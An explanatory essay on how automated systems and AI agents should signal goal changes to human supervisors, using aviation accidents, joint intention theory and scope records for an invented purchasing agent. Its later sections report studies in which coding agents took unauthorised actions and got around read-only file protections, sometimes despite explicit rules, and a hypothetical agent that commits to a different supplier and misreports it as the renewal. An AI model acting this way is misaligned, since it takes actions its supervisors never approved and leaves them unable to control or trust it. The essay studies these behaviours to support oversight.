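# How automated systems should tell human supervisors that a goal needs to change

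## What a change of goal is and who may approve it

People give automated systems goals, and a goal can stop fitting the circumstances while the system is pursuing it. For example, a runway may close while an autopilot is flying towards it, or a product that a purchasing program was told to buy may be discontinued. Someone then has to notice, decide what to pursue instead and make sure the people responsible know. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined this problem for several decades, first in cockpits and later in cars. The problem now also arises in offices, where companies give tasks to AI agents, which are systems that choose and take actions through software tools.

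Authority to approve a change of goal rests with the supervisor, who in cockpit studies is usually the pilot or operator. The system needs to distinguish a change of goal from the adjustments that any competent assistant makes without asking. Reporting every adjustment soon wears out the supervisor, but a system that reports none can spend money or fly a course that nobody approved.

### Steps, plans and goals

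A goal is a result that someone wants to bring about. A plan is an arrangement of steps that should lead to that result, and each step is a single action.

In an invented case, a manager tells a purchasing agent to renew a support contract with supplier A for at most €40,000 by Friday. The agent learns that A has withdrawn the product. Supplier B offers a substitute for €38,000, with a two-year commitment.

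The goal has changed if the person who gave the instruction would not accept the result as what they asked for. If A's ordering page had been down and the agent had emailed the order, only one step would have changed. If A had stopped offering online renewal, the agent would have had to request a quotation, negotiate it and return signed paperwork. That would have changed the whole plan, but the manager would still have got the contract she wanted. Buying from B changes the goal, even though B's price is under the ceiling.

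The last five words of that test matter most. Whether the manager would be *glad* to have a contract with B is a separate question, and it is much harder for the agent to answer because it depends on next year's budget, her opinion of B and other things she never typed. An agent that decides only by what would please her can justify almost any purchase.

Goals can serve larger goals, which complicates the distinction between a goal and a plan. The manager wants the renewal so that the software stays under support, and relative to that larger goal, buying from B looks like another plan. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes an agent as committed to a goal *p* relative to a reason *q*, which may be a larger goal that *p* serves. Here *p* is the renewal with A and *q* is continued support. The manager delegated only *p*. When *p* fails, the agent may correctly guess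 that buying from B would serve *q*, but it was not given *q* to pursue. If she had written "keep this software under support for less than €40,000, whoever supplies it", buying from B would have been a change of plan, and only the two-year term would have remained in doubt.

The test also misses unapproved ways of reaching the goal. Suppose A had still been selling the product and the agent had won a discount by sending A confidential data about the company's staff. The manager would get the contract she asked for, but she would have every reason to be furious. So a second check is needed against the authorised scope, which is the set of results, resources and side effects that the supervisor has approved. The scope includes the €40,000 ceiling, but it does not include a second year of obligations to B at any price.

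When the agent learns that A has withdrawn, it can respond in four ways. It can act, by signing with B and recording what it did. It can notify the manager that it is switching to B and carry on without waiting for a reply. It can ask her, and hold the purchase until she decides. Or it can stop and hand the task back, leaving her to deal with the expiring contract. The choice depends largely on how much harm a wrong guess would do compared with an interruption, but also on who has the right to decide.

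### The supervisor's part in the work

Engineers use the term supervisory control for arrangements in which a person sets goals and a machine does the direct controlling. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes the modern airliner this way: apart from take-off and, usually, landing, pilots leave most of the handling to automation and give it targets for heading, altitude and route. Olson takes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan a list of five roles that remain for the human:

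- Planning: deciding what to manipulate, how to judge the system's actions and what limits to impose. A crew that receives a clearance from air traffic control works out which autopilot setting will carry it out.
- Teaching: giving the system its targets or instructions.
- Monitoring: making small corrections, and detecting and diagnosing faults.
- Intervening: stepping in when the task is complete, when the machine asks for help or when it misbehaves.
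- Learning: carrying lessons over to the next occasion.

The manager did her planning when she settled on A, €40,000 and Friday, and her teaching when she typed the instruction. A withdrew after both steps. The withdrawal reopens the planning, which is her job, but the agent has the information. If the agent doesn't send her a message, she can find out only by monitoring, and Olson reports that people monitor automation badly, partly because they look for what they expect to see. A manager who expects a routine renewal has no reason to check whether A still sells the product.

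Supervisors also have to know how the system will interpret their instructions. A mode is a state of an automated system that determines what it pursues and how it interprets commands. Olson's example is the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew tried to enter a descent angle of 3.0 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and interpreted the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. Mode confusion is the belief that a system is in one mode when it is in another. It is a common cause of automation surprise, in which a system does something its supervisor did not expect. An office agent could fail in the same way if "Go ahead with B" led it to draft a contract in one mode and sign it in another.

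Not all of a machine's goals come from its supervisor. Olson notes that pilots supply most of an autopilot's targets, but designers supply some, such as the minimum and maximum airspeeds it always stays within, and pilots tend to know less about those. A purchasing agent may likewise have a built-in preference from its developer for finishing tasks or for the cheapest offer. A manager who reads "B costs less" may not realise that this reflects the developer's priority rather than her own.

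### Consent, exception and authority

Under management by consent, the system proposes an action and carries it out only after a person approves. Under management by exception, the system acts unless a person intervenes. The purchasing agent works by consent if it prepares B's contract and waits for the manager to approve it. It works by exception if it announces that it will sign on Friday at noon unless she objects. In practice, the arrangements differ in what happens when the manager doesn't respond. If she is on a plane all Friday, the agent leaves the contract unsigned under consent but commits the company to B for two years under exception.

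Management by exception works only if the person finds out in time to object. Some aviation equipment doesn't give pilots that chance. Automatic feathering systems on certain propeller aircraft turn the blades of a failed engine edge-on to the airflow to cut drag, and once the pilots have armed them, they act without warning. They help greatly when they work, but in several accidents they shut down healthy engines when the pilots' only consent had been to arm the system.

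Designers of AI agents face the same choice under newer names. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Approver is roughly the consent arrangement, and observer is close to exception. Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. That seems right. If the agent is better than the manager at comparing support contracts, its skill is a reason for her to listen to its comparison, but does not authorise it to commit her budget. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, make a similar point about present arrangements. They argue that delegating technical judgement to AI does not by itself determine who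 sets goals or answers for consequences, though they allow that future institutions may divide these responsibilities differently.

Olson uses the term "responsibility-authority double bind" for a situation in which a person answers for a system's operation but lacks the authority to take every necessary control action. Olson cites research from several domains in which separating responsibility from authority in this way led to poor operation. An agent that signs with B on its own puts the manager in much the same position, since she will have to defend two years of spending that she never chose.

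The user may also not be the supervisor. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI agent. If a budgeting agent had instructed the purchasing agent, the budgeting agent's agreement to B would not count as approval unless a person had delegated that authority to it. Human authority is limited too. A manager may be allowed to spend €40,000 but not to commit the company for two years, in which case the decision has to go to someone who can make that commitment. This is called escalation.

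### Why a private discovery creates a duty to tell

Authority explains why the agent should not simply sign with B, but not why it should tell the manager anything. The best-developed answer comes from research on teamwork. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) ask how driving in convoy differs from merely driving on the same road, since traffic rules coordinate the drivers in both cases. A year earlier, Levesque and colleagues had analysed a convoy in which one driver leads another until the follower knows the way home. Suppose each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If the leader then realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, his intention becomes pointless, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off.

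Two considerate drivers can misread each other even when neither has made such a discovery. If the leader takes an odd turn, the follower may wrongly conclude that the leader is lost. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may suppose that the follower has recognised his street. As long as either driver could make a private discovery without having to report it, the other can mistake any ambiguous movement for a sign of one.

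The remedy starts from individual commitment. A person has a persistent goal *p* if she believes that *p* is not yet true, wants it to become true, and goes on wanting it until she believes that it is true, that it never will be, or that her reason *q* for wanting it no longer holds. Replacing belief with mutual belief is not enough to extend this definition to a group. Mutual belief means that each party believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. Under the extended definition, the shared goal must last until everyone mutually believes that *p* is impossible, but a member who privately finds *p* impossible must drop it at once. The group therefore cannot have had a joint commitment to begin with.

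Levesque and colleagues repair the definition with what they call a weak goal. A member has *p* as a weak goal if she is pursuing it in the ordinary way, or if she has privately found that the matter is settled and now has the goal of making that mutually believed. Two parties have a joint persistent goal *p*, relative to *q*, when three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
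2. They mutually believe that each of them wants *p* to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that *p* is true, or never will be, or that *q* no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has *p* as a weak goal.

A member who makes a private discovery therefore stops working towards *p* and commits instead to letting the others know. The 1990 definition of a weak goal covers success and impossibility. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* adds irrelevance, and Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork*, finds the same three occasions for communication in the 1991 paper. For the purchasing agent, the goal is achieved if a colleague renewed the contract yesterday, impossible now that A has withdrawn the product, and irrelevant if the company has decided to abandon the software. The agent should tell the manager in all three cases.

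If the agent reliably reports when a goal ends, the supervisor can take silence to mean that the renewal is still in progress. Similarly, the leader of a proper convoy assumes that the follower is still behind him until he gets a signal. If the agent has no duty to report, she can't infer anything from silence and has to go back to monitoring.

Tambe shows what can happen when software teams have no general duty to report. In military simulations in 1995 and 1996, simulated helicopter pilots followed hand-written coordination rules. One commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. Another company waited indefinitely for word from a scout that had crashed into a hillside. Tambe replaced the hand-written rules with a system named STEAM, which used about 300 general rules built on joint intentions, so programmers no longer had to foresee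 each mishap to ensure that it was reported. When a step proves unachievable under STEAM, the team forms a joint intention to replan instead of treating the mission as failed. This is good evidence that programmers can build in a duty to report, but weak evidence about reporting to human supervisors, who may read messages late or not at all.

Hoffman criticized the theory for being too far from real implementation and adding little to common sense. STEAM had already addressed much of the first criticism. The second may well be fair, but it matters less to a designer than to a philosopher, because a designer has to program any common sense about convoys that the software needs.

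A more technical doubt is whether two parties who communicate by email can be expected to reach mutual belief. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) show by example that joint behaviour can occur without common belief in the standard sense. They argue that a variant tied to actions, "action-stamped common belief", is in a sense necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour. For delegation, this probably relaxes the timing of the duty to inform more than the duty itself. The manager need not learn of A's withdrawal at the same time as the agent, as long as she knows before she next does something that depends on A's support, such as telling her own department that support is secure.

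### Where delegation differs from teamwork

Part of the theory applies readily to delegation. Smith and Cohen's *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* defines requests and confirmations so that a request followed by a confirmation creates a joint persistent goal. The definitions are meant for people delegating tasks to software as well as for software communicating with software. The goal depends on the requester's continuing commitment to it, so if the manager withdraws her request, the agent loses its reason for pursuing the renewal.

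Once the manager and agent mutually believe that the renewal is impossible, their joint commitment ends and joint intention theory demands nothing further of either. This is workable for teammates, since any of them may propose a new goal and each must agree before it binds the team, though Tambe leaves open how they should negotiate after a refusal. A manager, however, can choose B, raise the ceiling or cancel the task on her own authority, and the agent can do none of these. The theory gives the agent a reason to notify her, but not to request her approval for a new goal. An agent that wrote "A has withdrawn the product, so I have signed with B" would have fully met its duty to tell her, but would still have bound the company without permission.

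Authority also affects who decides that a goal is unachievable. For simplicity, Levesque and colleagues assume that an agent never changes its mind once it believes a goal is unachievable, and that the parties can always reach the right mutual belief. A real supervisor may know that A quietly keeps old customers on, or may telephone A and get an exception, so she needs to be able to reject the agent's finding and send the agent back to work. The theory's escape clause helps a little, since *q* can include an expiry date, such as Friday.

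Last, a goal can deserve reconsideration while it is still achievable. Suppose A still sold the product for €40,000 and B offered its substitute for €25,000. The renewal is not achieved, impossible or irrelevant, so under the theory the agent has nothing to report, although most managers would want to know about the €15,000 saving. The theory also omits conflicts between goals. Levesque and colleagues remark in a footnote that an agent ought to be able to drop a goal that clashes with a more important one, but they leave this out of the definition. Teammates would discuss how to rank the goals, but in delegation the supervisor ranks them, so an agent that finds a clash needs her answer before it gives up either goal.

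## How people lose track of what automation is trying to do

An autopilot changes goals many times in a flight. For example, it climbs to a chosen altitude and then holds it, or flies towards a radio beam and then follows the beam down to the runway. Pilots want most of these changes and don't have to approve each one. Problems start when pilots miss a change, because they keep instructing and monitoring the autopilot as if it still had the old goal.

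### Changes that nobody ordered

Early automation changed mode only when an operator told it to. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) contrasts this with the flight management system, a computer that can steer an airliner along a programmed route from take-off to landing. This system also changes mode on its own, either when the aircraft reaches a programmed target or to keep it out of an unsafe state. For example, if the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 selects too steep a climb, the system switches to another climb mode that protects the airspeed.

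*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses the term "indirect mode changes" for cases in which a system changes its own status and behaviour based on its interpretation of the pilot's inputs, its internal logic and the conditions its sensors detect. These changes are easy to miss because the pilot may well have contributed to them. A pilot who presses a button and sees a response has no particular reason to suspect that the button also did something else.

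This probably happened before a crash at Bangalore in 1990. As Sarter and Woods reconstruct it, the pilot selected a lower altitude without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier. The autopilot had already begun to level off, and selecting a lower altitude during this phase started a mode called "open descent". In this mode the engines go to idle, and the autopilot lowers the nose to hold the selected speed and does not apply any altitude limits in the programmed route. The crew found out ten seconds before impact, which was too late with the engines at idle. Pilots could also start an open descent in two more deliberate ways, so this pilot may have known the mode well and still not expected it then.

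Changing the landing runway can have a similar side effect. Olson describes flight computers that respond by deleting all the altitude limits, because limits set for one approach may not be appropriate for another. That reason is sound, but a human navigator would ask the captain which limits still applied. The pilots asked only for a different runway, so they often don't check the limits and don't discover that they are gone.

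A crew can misunderstand the automation for some time before it surprises them. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover their misunderstanding from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than from the displays that report the automation's status. For example, the aircraft may fly past the point where it should have started down, or climb through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then, the crew may not have enough time to recover.

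### Strasbourg

In the Strasbourg crash of 1992, the A320's autopilot treated the crew's descent angle as a rate of descent. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit display that makes this mistake easy. Pilots enter both kinds of target in the same window, and the active mode determines whether the system treats the number as an angle or a rate. "Two point five degrees" and "two thousand five hundred feet per minute" are hard to confuse when spoken, but they look almost the same in the window.

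Olson's figure of 3.0 degrees for the intended angle may be slightly wrong. If the A320's window worked as Sarter and Woods describe, the crew more likely entered 3.3, which the autopilot would have treated as 3,300 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft on a 3.3-degree slope loses about 880 feet per minute, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute is nearly four times as steep.

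The crew could see the number they had entered and an indication of the active mode. The number looked right, so rereading it would only have reassured them. They also had to read the mode indication, and Olson notes that pilots often don't notice such indications. The descent rate was another clue, but a crew that checks only for what it expects can miss that too. The aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway.

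### Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, the pilots of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya, Japan, knew which mode the aircraft was in and still lost control. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the last 100 seconds of the flight from the recorders. The first officer was flying by hand towards the runway when he accidentally triggered the "go lever", which starts a go-around, the manoeuvre in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. The lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever and moves in the same direction as a pilot's hand when reducing thrust, so a pilot can catch it during normal use.

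| Local time | Crew | Aircraft and automation |
|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | The first officer triggers the go lever at about 1,070 feet. | Go-around mode starts and thrust increases. |
| 20:14:10 | The captain points out the mistake and then says "disengage it". | Go-around mode stays on. |
| 20:14:18 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots. | The autopilots begin to fly a go-around. |
| Next 18 seconds | The first officer pushes the control wheel forward to descend. | The stabiliser moves from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. |
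| 20:14:30 and 20:14:45 | The captain warns that go-around mode is still on. | Go-around mode stays on. |
| 20:14:49 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots at about 700 feet. | The stabiliser stays where it is. |
| 20:14:57 | The first officer has eased his push slightly. | Stall protection adds thrust, which raises the nose. |
| 20:15:03 | The captain takes the controls and still tries to land. | The nose keeps rising. |
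| 20:15:11 | The captain gives up the landing and applies full thrust. | The aircraft climbs steeply to about 1,730 feet, stalls and hits the ground at 20:15:45. |

The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board. Two surfaces on an aircraft's tail raise and lower the nose. The pilot moves the elevators with the control wheel. The elevators are hinged to the stabiliser, a much larger surface that the autopilot adjusts to keep the aircraft balanced. The autopilots were set to climb, but the first officer was trying to descend. His push on the wheel overpowered them at the elevators, so they moved the stabiliser to raise the nose. For a while the two surfaces cancelled each other out and the aircraft flew almost level, which hid the conflict from both pilots.

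A push of more than 15 kilograms on the wheel disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in the landing and go-around modes. In those two modes, the pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators, but the autopilot kept control of the stabiliser however hard he pushed. The investigators found the operating manual's caution about this hard to understand.

The cockpit recording shows that the captain recognised the accidental selection of go-around mode within about five seconds, and GO AROUND stayed on the mode display while he repeated his warnings. Olson attributes the pilots' confusion about the system's behaviour to that selection, but they seem to have been unaware of other things. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, they did not understand how to leave the mode. They probably pressed the button for landing mode, which has no effect during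 a go-around until the crew selects another mode. The captain may not have realised that the autopilots were engaged, since the recording contains no clear mention of it and the investigators could not establish which pilot had engaged them. Or he may have known and believed that the first officer could overpower them, as his experience on the Boeing 747 could have led him to expect.

Neither pilot appears to have known the stabiliser's position. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the US aviation regulator's account of the accident, explains that the position indicators and trim wheels were on the centre pedestal, outside the view of a pilot looking ahead and hard to read in a dark cockpit. A sound warned of stabiliser movement when pilots used their own switches, but Airbus had removed it for movements that the autopilot commanded.

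Disconnecting the autopilots removed the unwanted goal but left its effects in place. Two seconds later the first officer told the captain, "I still cannot push it down", and the captain took over twelve seconds after that. He then moved the stabiliser only in short bursts, which suggests that he still did not know how far out of position it was. The first officer had never reported that he could not change the mode, and the captain had never checked whether he had changed it. Under Cohen and Levesque's theory, the first officer should have told the captain about the problem, just as a convoy driver who has lost his way should signal his partner.

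The investigators found no malfunction that contributed to the accident. The automation performed as its designers intended, which Woods and Sarter say is an explanation designers often give when people and machines fail to coordinate. But the designers had warnings from incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991, in which crews ended up with a badly placed stabiliser. In the 1989 incident, at Helsinki, a captain had triggered the go levers by accident. According to the FAA, the design was based on the assumption that crews would not push against an engaged autopilot for long.

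In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that made a push of more than 15 kilograms also disconnect the autopilot during a go-around above 400 feet. Airbus labelled the change "recommended", and China Airlines decided to wait until the computers needed repair before installing it. The modification might well have saved the aircraft, because it made a sustained push work as an instruction to stop, which is what the first officer meant by it.

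### How much pilots know about their automation

Two accidents can't show how many pilots would make similar mistakes. Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft, and six were about to finish their training for it. Each pilot flew an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco with an instructor in the other seat. During the flight, an observer introduced failures and the experimenters asked what the pilot expected the automation to do next.

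Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse when the experimenters asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Only four of the 20 disconnected it at once, and one of them was following procedure without knowing the reason. Another three remembered the step when asked about it directly. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning that the pilot can recite a fact but doesn't think of it when it matters.

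Leaving a mode was also hard. The experimenters asked pilots how to disengage the automatic approach once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's guidance beams, as they might have to do to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, and seven knew none. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button a second time would work. Similarly, the crew at Nagoya wanted to get out of a mode and pressed the wrong button.

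In another test, the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway failed, and the display showed this by removing symbols. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The experimenters did not measure detection times precisely, but the observation suggests that people are poor at noticing that something is no longer there.

Pilots also entered new targets without activating a mode to pursue them. Five of the six trainees made this mistake, nine times in all, and two of the 14 experienced pilots made it once each. The pilots were then surprised that the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods compare the automation with a human colleague, who would take a new altitude as an instruction to fly to it.

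Sarter and Woods chose the tasks to expose weaknesses they suspected from earlier research, and many of the results came from asking pilots questions rather than watching them act under pressure, so these failure rates are not estimates for ordinary flights. The study is better evidence of gaps in pilots' knowledge, including gaps they were unaware of. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Normal flying had seldom required the missing knowledge, and pilots could get by with the few methods they knew well.

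A later and larger study points the same way. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation had surprised its crew, and analysed 178 of the questionnaires. When an aircraft overshot the beam that lines it up with the runway after a sharp turn, 83% of pilots gave only sound explanations. A pilot flying by hand would have overshot for the same reason. Results were worse for events with no equivalent in manual flying. In one of them, much as at Bangalore, a pilot selects a new altitude while the autopilot is levelling off, and the aircraft ignores it and keeps climbing. There, 49% gave only sound explanations. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 19% to 86% across the events, but those figures appear to be numbers of pilots.)

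The questionnaire also asked about a runway change, and the result differed from that for the deleted altitude limits. In this scenario, the crew enters the new runway correctly, but the aircraft continues on its old heading. Approach routes usually depend on the runway, so changing it can leave a gap in the programmed route, and the computer may hold the last valid heading instead of closing the gap. The gap doesn't appear if the crew makes the change before a point that both approaches share. Only 29% of pilots gave nothing but sound explanations, and 58% gave no sound explanation. Runway changes usually work, so pilots have little chance to learn why they occasionally don't.

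Neither flying experience nor the source of a pilot's automation training predicted performance. This finding counts most against the hope that practice will solve the problem. The evidence is limited because pilots answered on paper and some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft they flew. Even so, it is hard to dispute Mauro and colleagues' conclusion that existing training did not reliably produce a deep understanding of the automation.

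### Faulty knowledge or a story that held too long

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), de Boer and Dekker used a field survey of aviation to compare two explanations. The first is normative and focuses on individual cognition, judging what pilots knew and noticed against what they should have. The second focuses on sensemaking, the continuing effort to fit events into a coherent account. It treats cognition as distributed, meaning that understanding depends on how people, instruments and automation work together. De Boer and Dekker report that their data fit the sensemaking explanation well.

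There are good reasons to favour the explanation from individual cognition. Most of the 20 pilots in the 737 study did not understand how the automatic throttle behaved during take-off, and that is true whatever role teamwork played. The explanation also clearly predicts that pilots with better knowledge should be surprised less often and that teaching them the right facts should help. But it doesn't easily explain why some pilots knew the facts and didn't use them, or why the captain at Nagoya, who had identified the mode correctly, let the approach continue for almost another minute.

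Sensemaking explains the captain's actions better. He could see the runway, the aircraft was coming back towards the correct path, and he had told the first officer to deal with the mode. All of this supported the view that the approach was untidy but recoverable. The evidence against it was the resistance in the wheel, which only the first officer could feel. When the captain finally felt it himself, he asked, "How come like this?"

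One can tell a sensemaking story after almost any accident, so it is hard to say in advance what would count against that view. A survey also captures only the surprises that pilots noticed and remembered, and misses confusions that had no consequences. The two explanations seem compatible, but they lead to different priorities. Airlines should train pilots if the main problem is a lack of knowledge, while designers should make mistaken accounts easier to discover if the main problem is that pilots hold on to them for too long. Woods and Sarter ask for both. They treat these accidents as failures of coordination between people and machines, and consider "human error" and "too much automation" inadequate diagnoses.

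### Three conditions, and how they apply to AI agents

Woods and Sarter conclude that automation surprises are most likely when three conditions occur together:

- The system acts on its own, without an instruction from its human partner immediately beforehand.
- The user's mental model, meaning the user's understanding of how the system works in different situations, has gaps.
- The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

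They drew these conditions mainly from cockpits and found similar patterns in critical-care medicine. Applying the conditions to an AI agent built on a language model is an extrapolation, and some transfer better than others.

An office agent acts without an instruction nearly all the time. For example, a manager typed one instruction telling a purchasing agent to renew a contract with supplier A. The agent then ran searches, sent emails and filled in forms without any further instructions. Harmless steps can be uninstructed as easily as dangerous ones, so the lack of an instruction doesn't help her identify which steps to worry about.

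The idea of an indirect mode change is more useful to her. Suppose the agent reads on a reseller's website that B's product is the "successor" to A's, and treats a contract with B as the renewal. Her instruction, its own processing and what it read have together changed its goal, much as inputs, logic and sensors together change an autopilot's mode. Airbus's engineers could in principle list every condition that switched the A300 from one mode to another, but nobody could do that for the web pages and emails that might lead an agent to pursue something else.

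**Gaps in the user's model** are harder to close for a language-model agent than for an autopilot. The flight computer follows fixed rules, so Mauro and colleagues could mark an explanation as right or wrong, and better training could teach pilots those rules. A language-model agent has no fixed list of modes for the manager to learn. She may have watched it complete fifty renewals and still be unable to predict what it will do when a supplier withdraws a product.

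Ordinary language may also hide the gap. A pilot who enters a target but forgets to activate a mode soon notices that the aircraft is not responding. A language model usually produces something sensible from an incomplete instruction, so the manager learns to leave more unsaid. If the agent fills in the missing part differently than she would have, its work is still fluent, so she has little reason to suspect it. Sarter and Woods note that people lose track of a system more easily when someone else can instruct it without their consent, as could happen if a colleague told the purchasing agent to favour suppliers with longer contracts.

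A developer can reduce the problem by giving the agent a few modes and enforcing them in software that the language model doesn't control. In one mode, for example, the agent could draft contracts but not send them, and in another it could sign them. The manager could learn these modes in a minute. She would then know whether the agent could commit the company to a supplier, even though she couldn't predict which supplier it would choose.

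**Weak feedback.** An agent has an advantage over an autopilot because it can explain itself. The captain at Nagoya could read GO AROUND, but he could not ask the autopilot why the nose would not go down. One sentence would have been enough to tell him that the autopilots were moving the stabiliser against the first officer's push. Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. A manager can ask an agent the same four questions during a task and get answers about that particular contract.

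She has to think of asking, though, and an activity log doesn't solve this. Woods and Sarter distinguish data that is merely available from data a person can easily interpret. They judge a display by whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing an error failed to spot it among many similar-looking numbers. B's name on line 212 of a 300-line log would probably be no easier to spot. The agent has to alert her to the change without being asked, using cues strong enough for her to notice. Otherwise she may learn of it from B's first invoice, just as pilots learn of a mode change from the movement of the aircraft.

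An agent's explanation can also repeat its mistake. If the agent has wrongly classified the contract with B as a renewal, it may report that it has completed the renewal, and it may answer further questions with more detail based on the same error. The manager needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation, such as the supplier's name and the length of the commitment, copied directly from the contract.

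## Detecting that the goal has changed

If an agent has come to treat a purchase from a different supplier as "the renewal", asking it whether it is still renewing the contract won't reveal the change. Someone has to define in writing what counts as the renewal before the agent starts, and keep that definition where the agent can't reinterpret it. Comparing the agent's current plan with the written definition then shows whether the goal has changed.

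### The scope record

A scope record for one task needs to include at least the object, the limits, the forbidden effects and the deadline. The table shows these entries for the purchasing example, in which A has withdrawn its product and B offers a two-year substitute for €38,000.

| Entry | What the manager approved | The plan to buy from B |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Renewal of the support contract with A | Fails: different supplier and product |
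| Limits | At most €40,000; no term stated | Price passes; nobody has approved a two-year term |
| Forbidden effects | No disclosure of staff data, no changes to other contracts | Passes |
| Deadline | Friday | Passes if B can sign in time |

A single failed check should be enough to stop an agent. B's offer passes more checks than it fails, so an agent that weighed passes against failures might go ahead anyway.

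The manager never mentioned a term, so the agent needs a rule for details its instructions leave out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safety check for the company's coding agent, gives a strict rule that whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, the manager has approved neither the two-year term nor B itself.

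Each entry in the record should show its source. Here the manager supplied the object, the ceiling and the deadline, and company policy supplied the forbidden effects. Any entry the agent inferred is only a proposal until the manager confirms it. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the record, because it could copy its own misreading into the standard that others use to check its work.

A useful optional entry is the reason for the task, in this case continued support for the software, so that the agent can notice if the reason disappears. Another is a list of news the manager wants even when the plan is within scope, such as a much cheaper offer from B.

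A human assistant would need less explicit guidance, because managers pass on their plans and values to staff through training and conversation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that these channels are unreliable with an AI agent. Closer monitoring doesn't make up for this, because reviewing every action defeats the purpose of delegating, and reviewing overall patterns comes too late for harms that build up over many small steps. The paper proposes that the person set a "normative agenda" in advance, consisting of rules, constraints, values and conditions for escalation, and revise it after inspecting the results. A scope record is such an agenda for a single task.

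Their argument is philosophical, but experiments on coding agents support the advice to write the scope down. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an action overeager if the prompt doesn't authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a location the researchers have listed as sensitive. By this definition, it would be overeager for the purchasing agent to accept B's offer, but not to read B's public price list. On paired versions of the same tasks, Claude Code took overeager actions in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't state the scope and in 0.0% when it did.

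When an agent follows a scope statement, testers learn little about how well it infers limits, which Qu and colleagues treat as a problem for testing. For a designer, an agent that follows the statement is close to the desired result. However, a manager writing such a statement doesn't know where the dangers are, as the researchers did, and has to guess.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested how a project rule against changing read-only files affects coding agents. They took 100 real coding sessions and had another model continue each one by simulating the user and the computer's responses. In each continuation, the coding agent needed to edit a file and found that it was read-only. Without the rule, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each got around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. With the rule,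 GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still got around the protection in 13 sessions. An agent without the rule might have taken the error for a broken file permission, but that doesn't explain the 13 sessions in which Kimi K3 had the rule.

Because an agent can break a written rule, it is better for software to enforce it where possible, but the available controls can't enforce most rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares security rules in project instruction files with Claude Code's built-in permission settings. By its automated estimate, the settings could enforce 16.6% of the rules and 6.9% of those about authorisation or approval. Human labels suggest the estimate is too high. One difficulty is that a setting can block a command, a file path or a web domain, but a rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains.

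The purchasing record has the same difficulty. A payment system can refuse any amount above €40,000 and any payee except A, but deciding whether a contract with A's reseller counts as a renewal takes judgement. Designers should phrase entries so that software can check them, for example "payee: supplier A" rather than "renew as usual".

### When to compare

Software can compare a plan with a record cheaply, but a comparison helps only if it happens before the agent does something it can't take back. Five points cover most tasks:

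1. When the agent has a plan and has not yet acted on it.
2. When a step fails, or a fact behind the plan turns out to be wrong.
3. Before any step that spends money, commits the company, discloses information or is hard to undo.
4. When one agent hands work to another.
5. Before the agent reports that the task is complete.

The purchasing agent finds nothing wrong in the comparison at the start. When A withdraws, the agent makes another comparison, which fails because B is not A. The agent can keep collecting information about B, but it can't sign.

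If the agent misses this because it mistakes B's product for the "successor" to A's, the comparison before signing should still reveal the error, as long as it uses the supplier's name from the contract. A comparison before the final report would be too late to prevent the commitment, but the manager would at least learn of it before B's first invoice.

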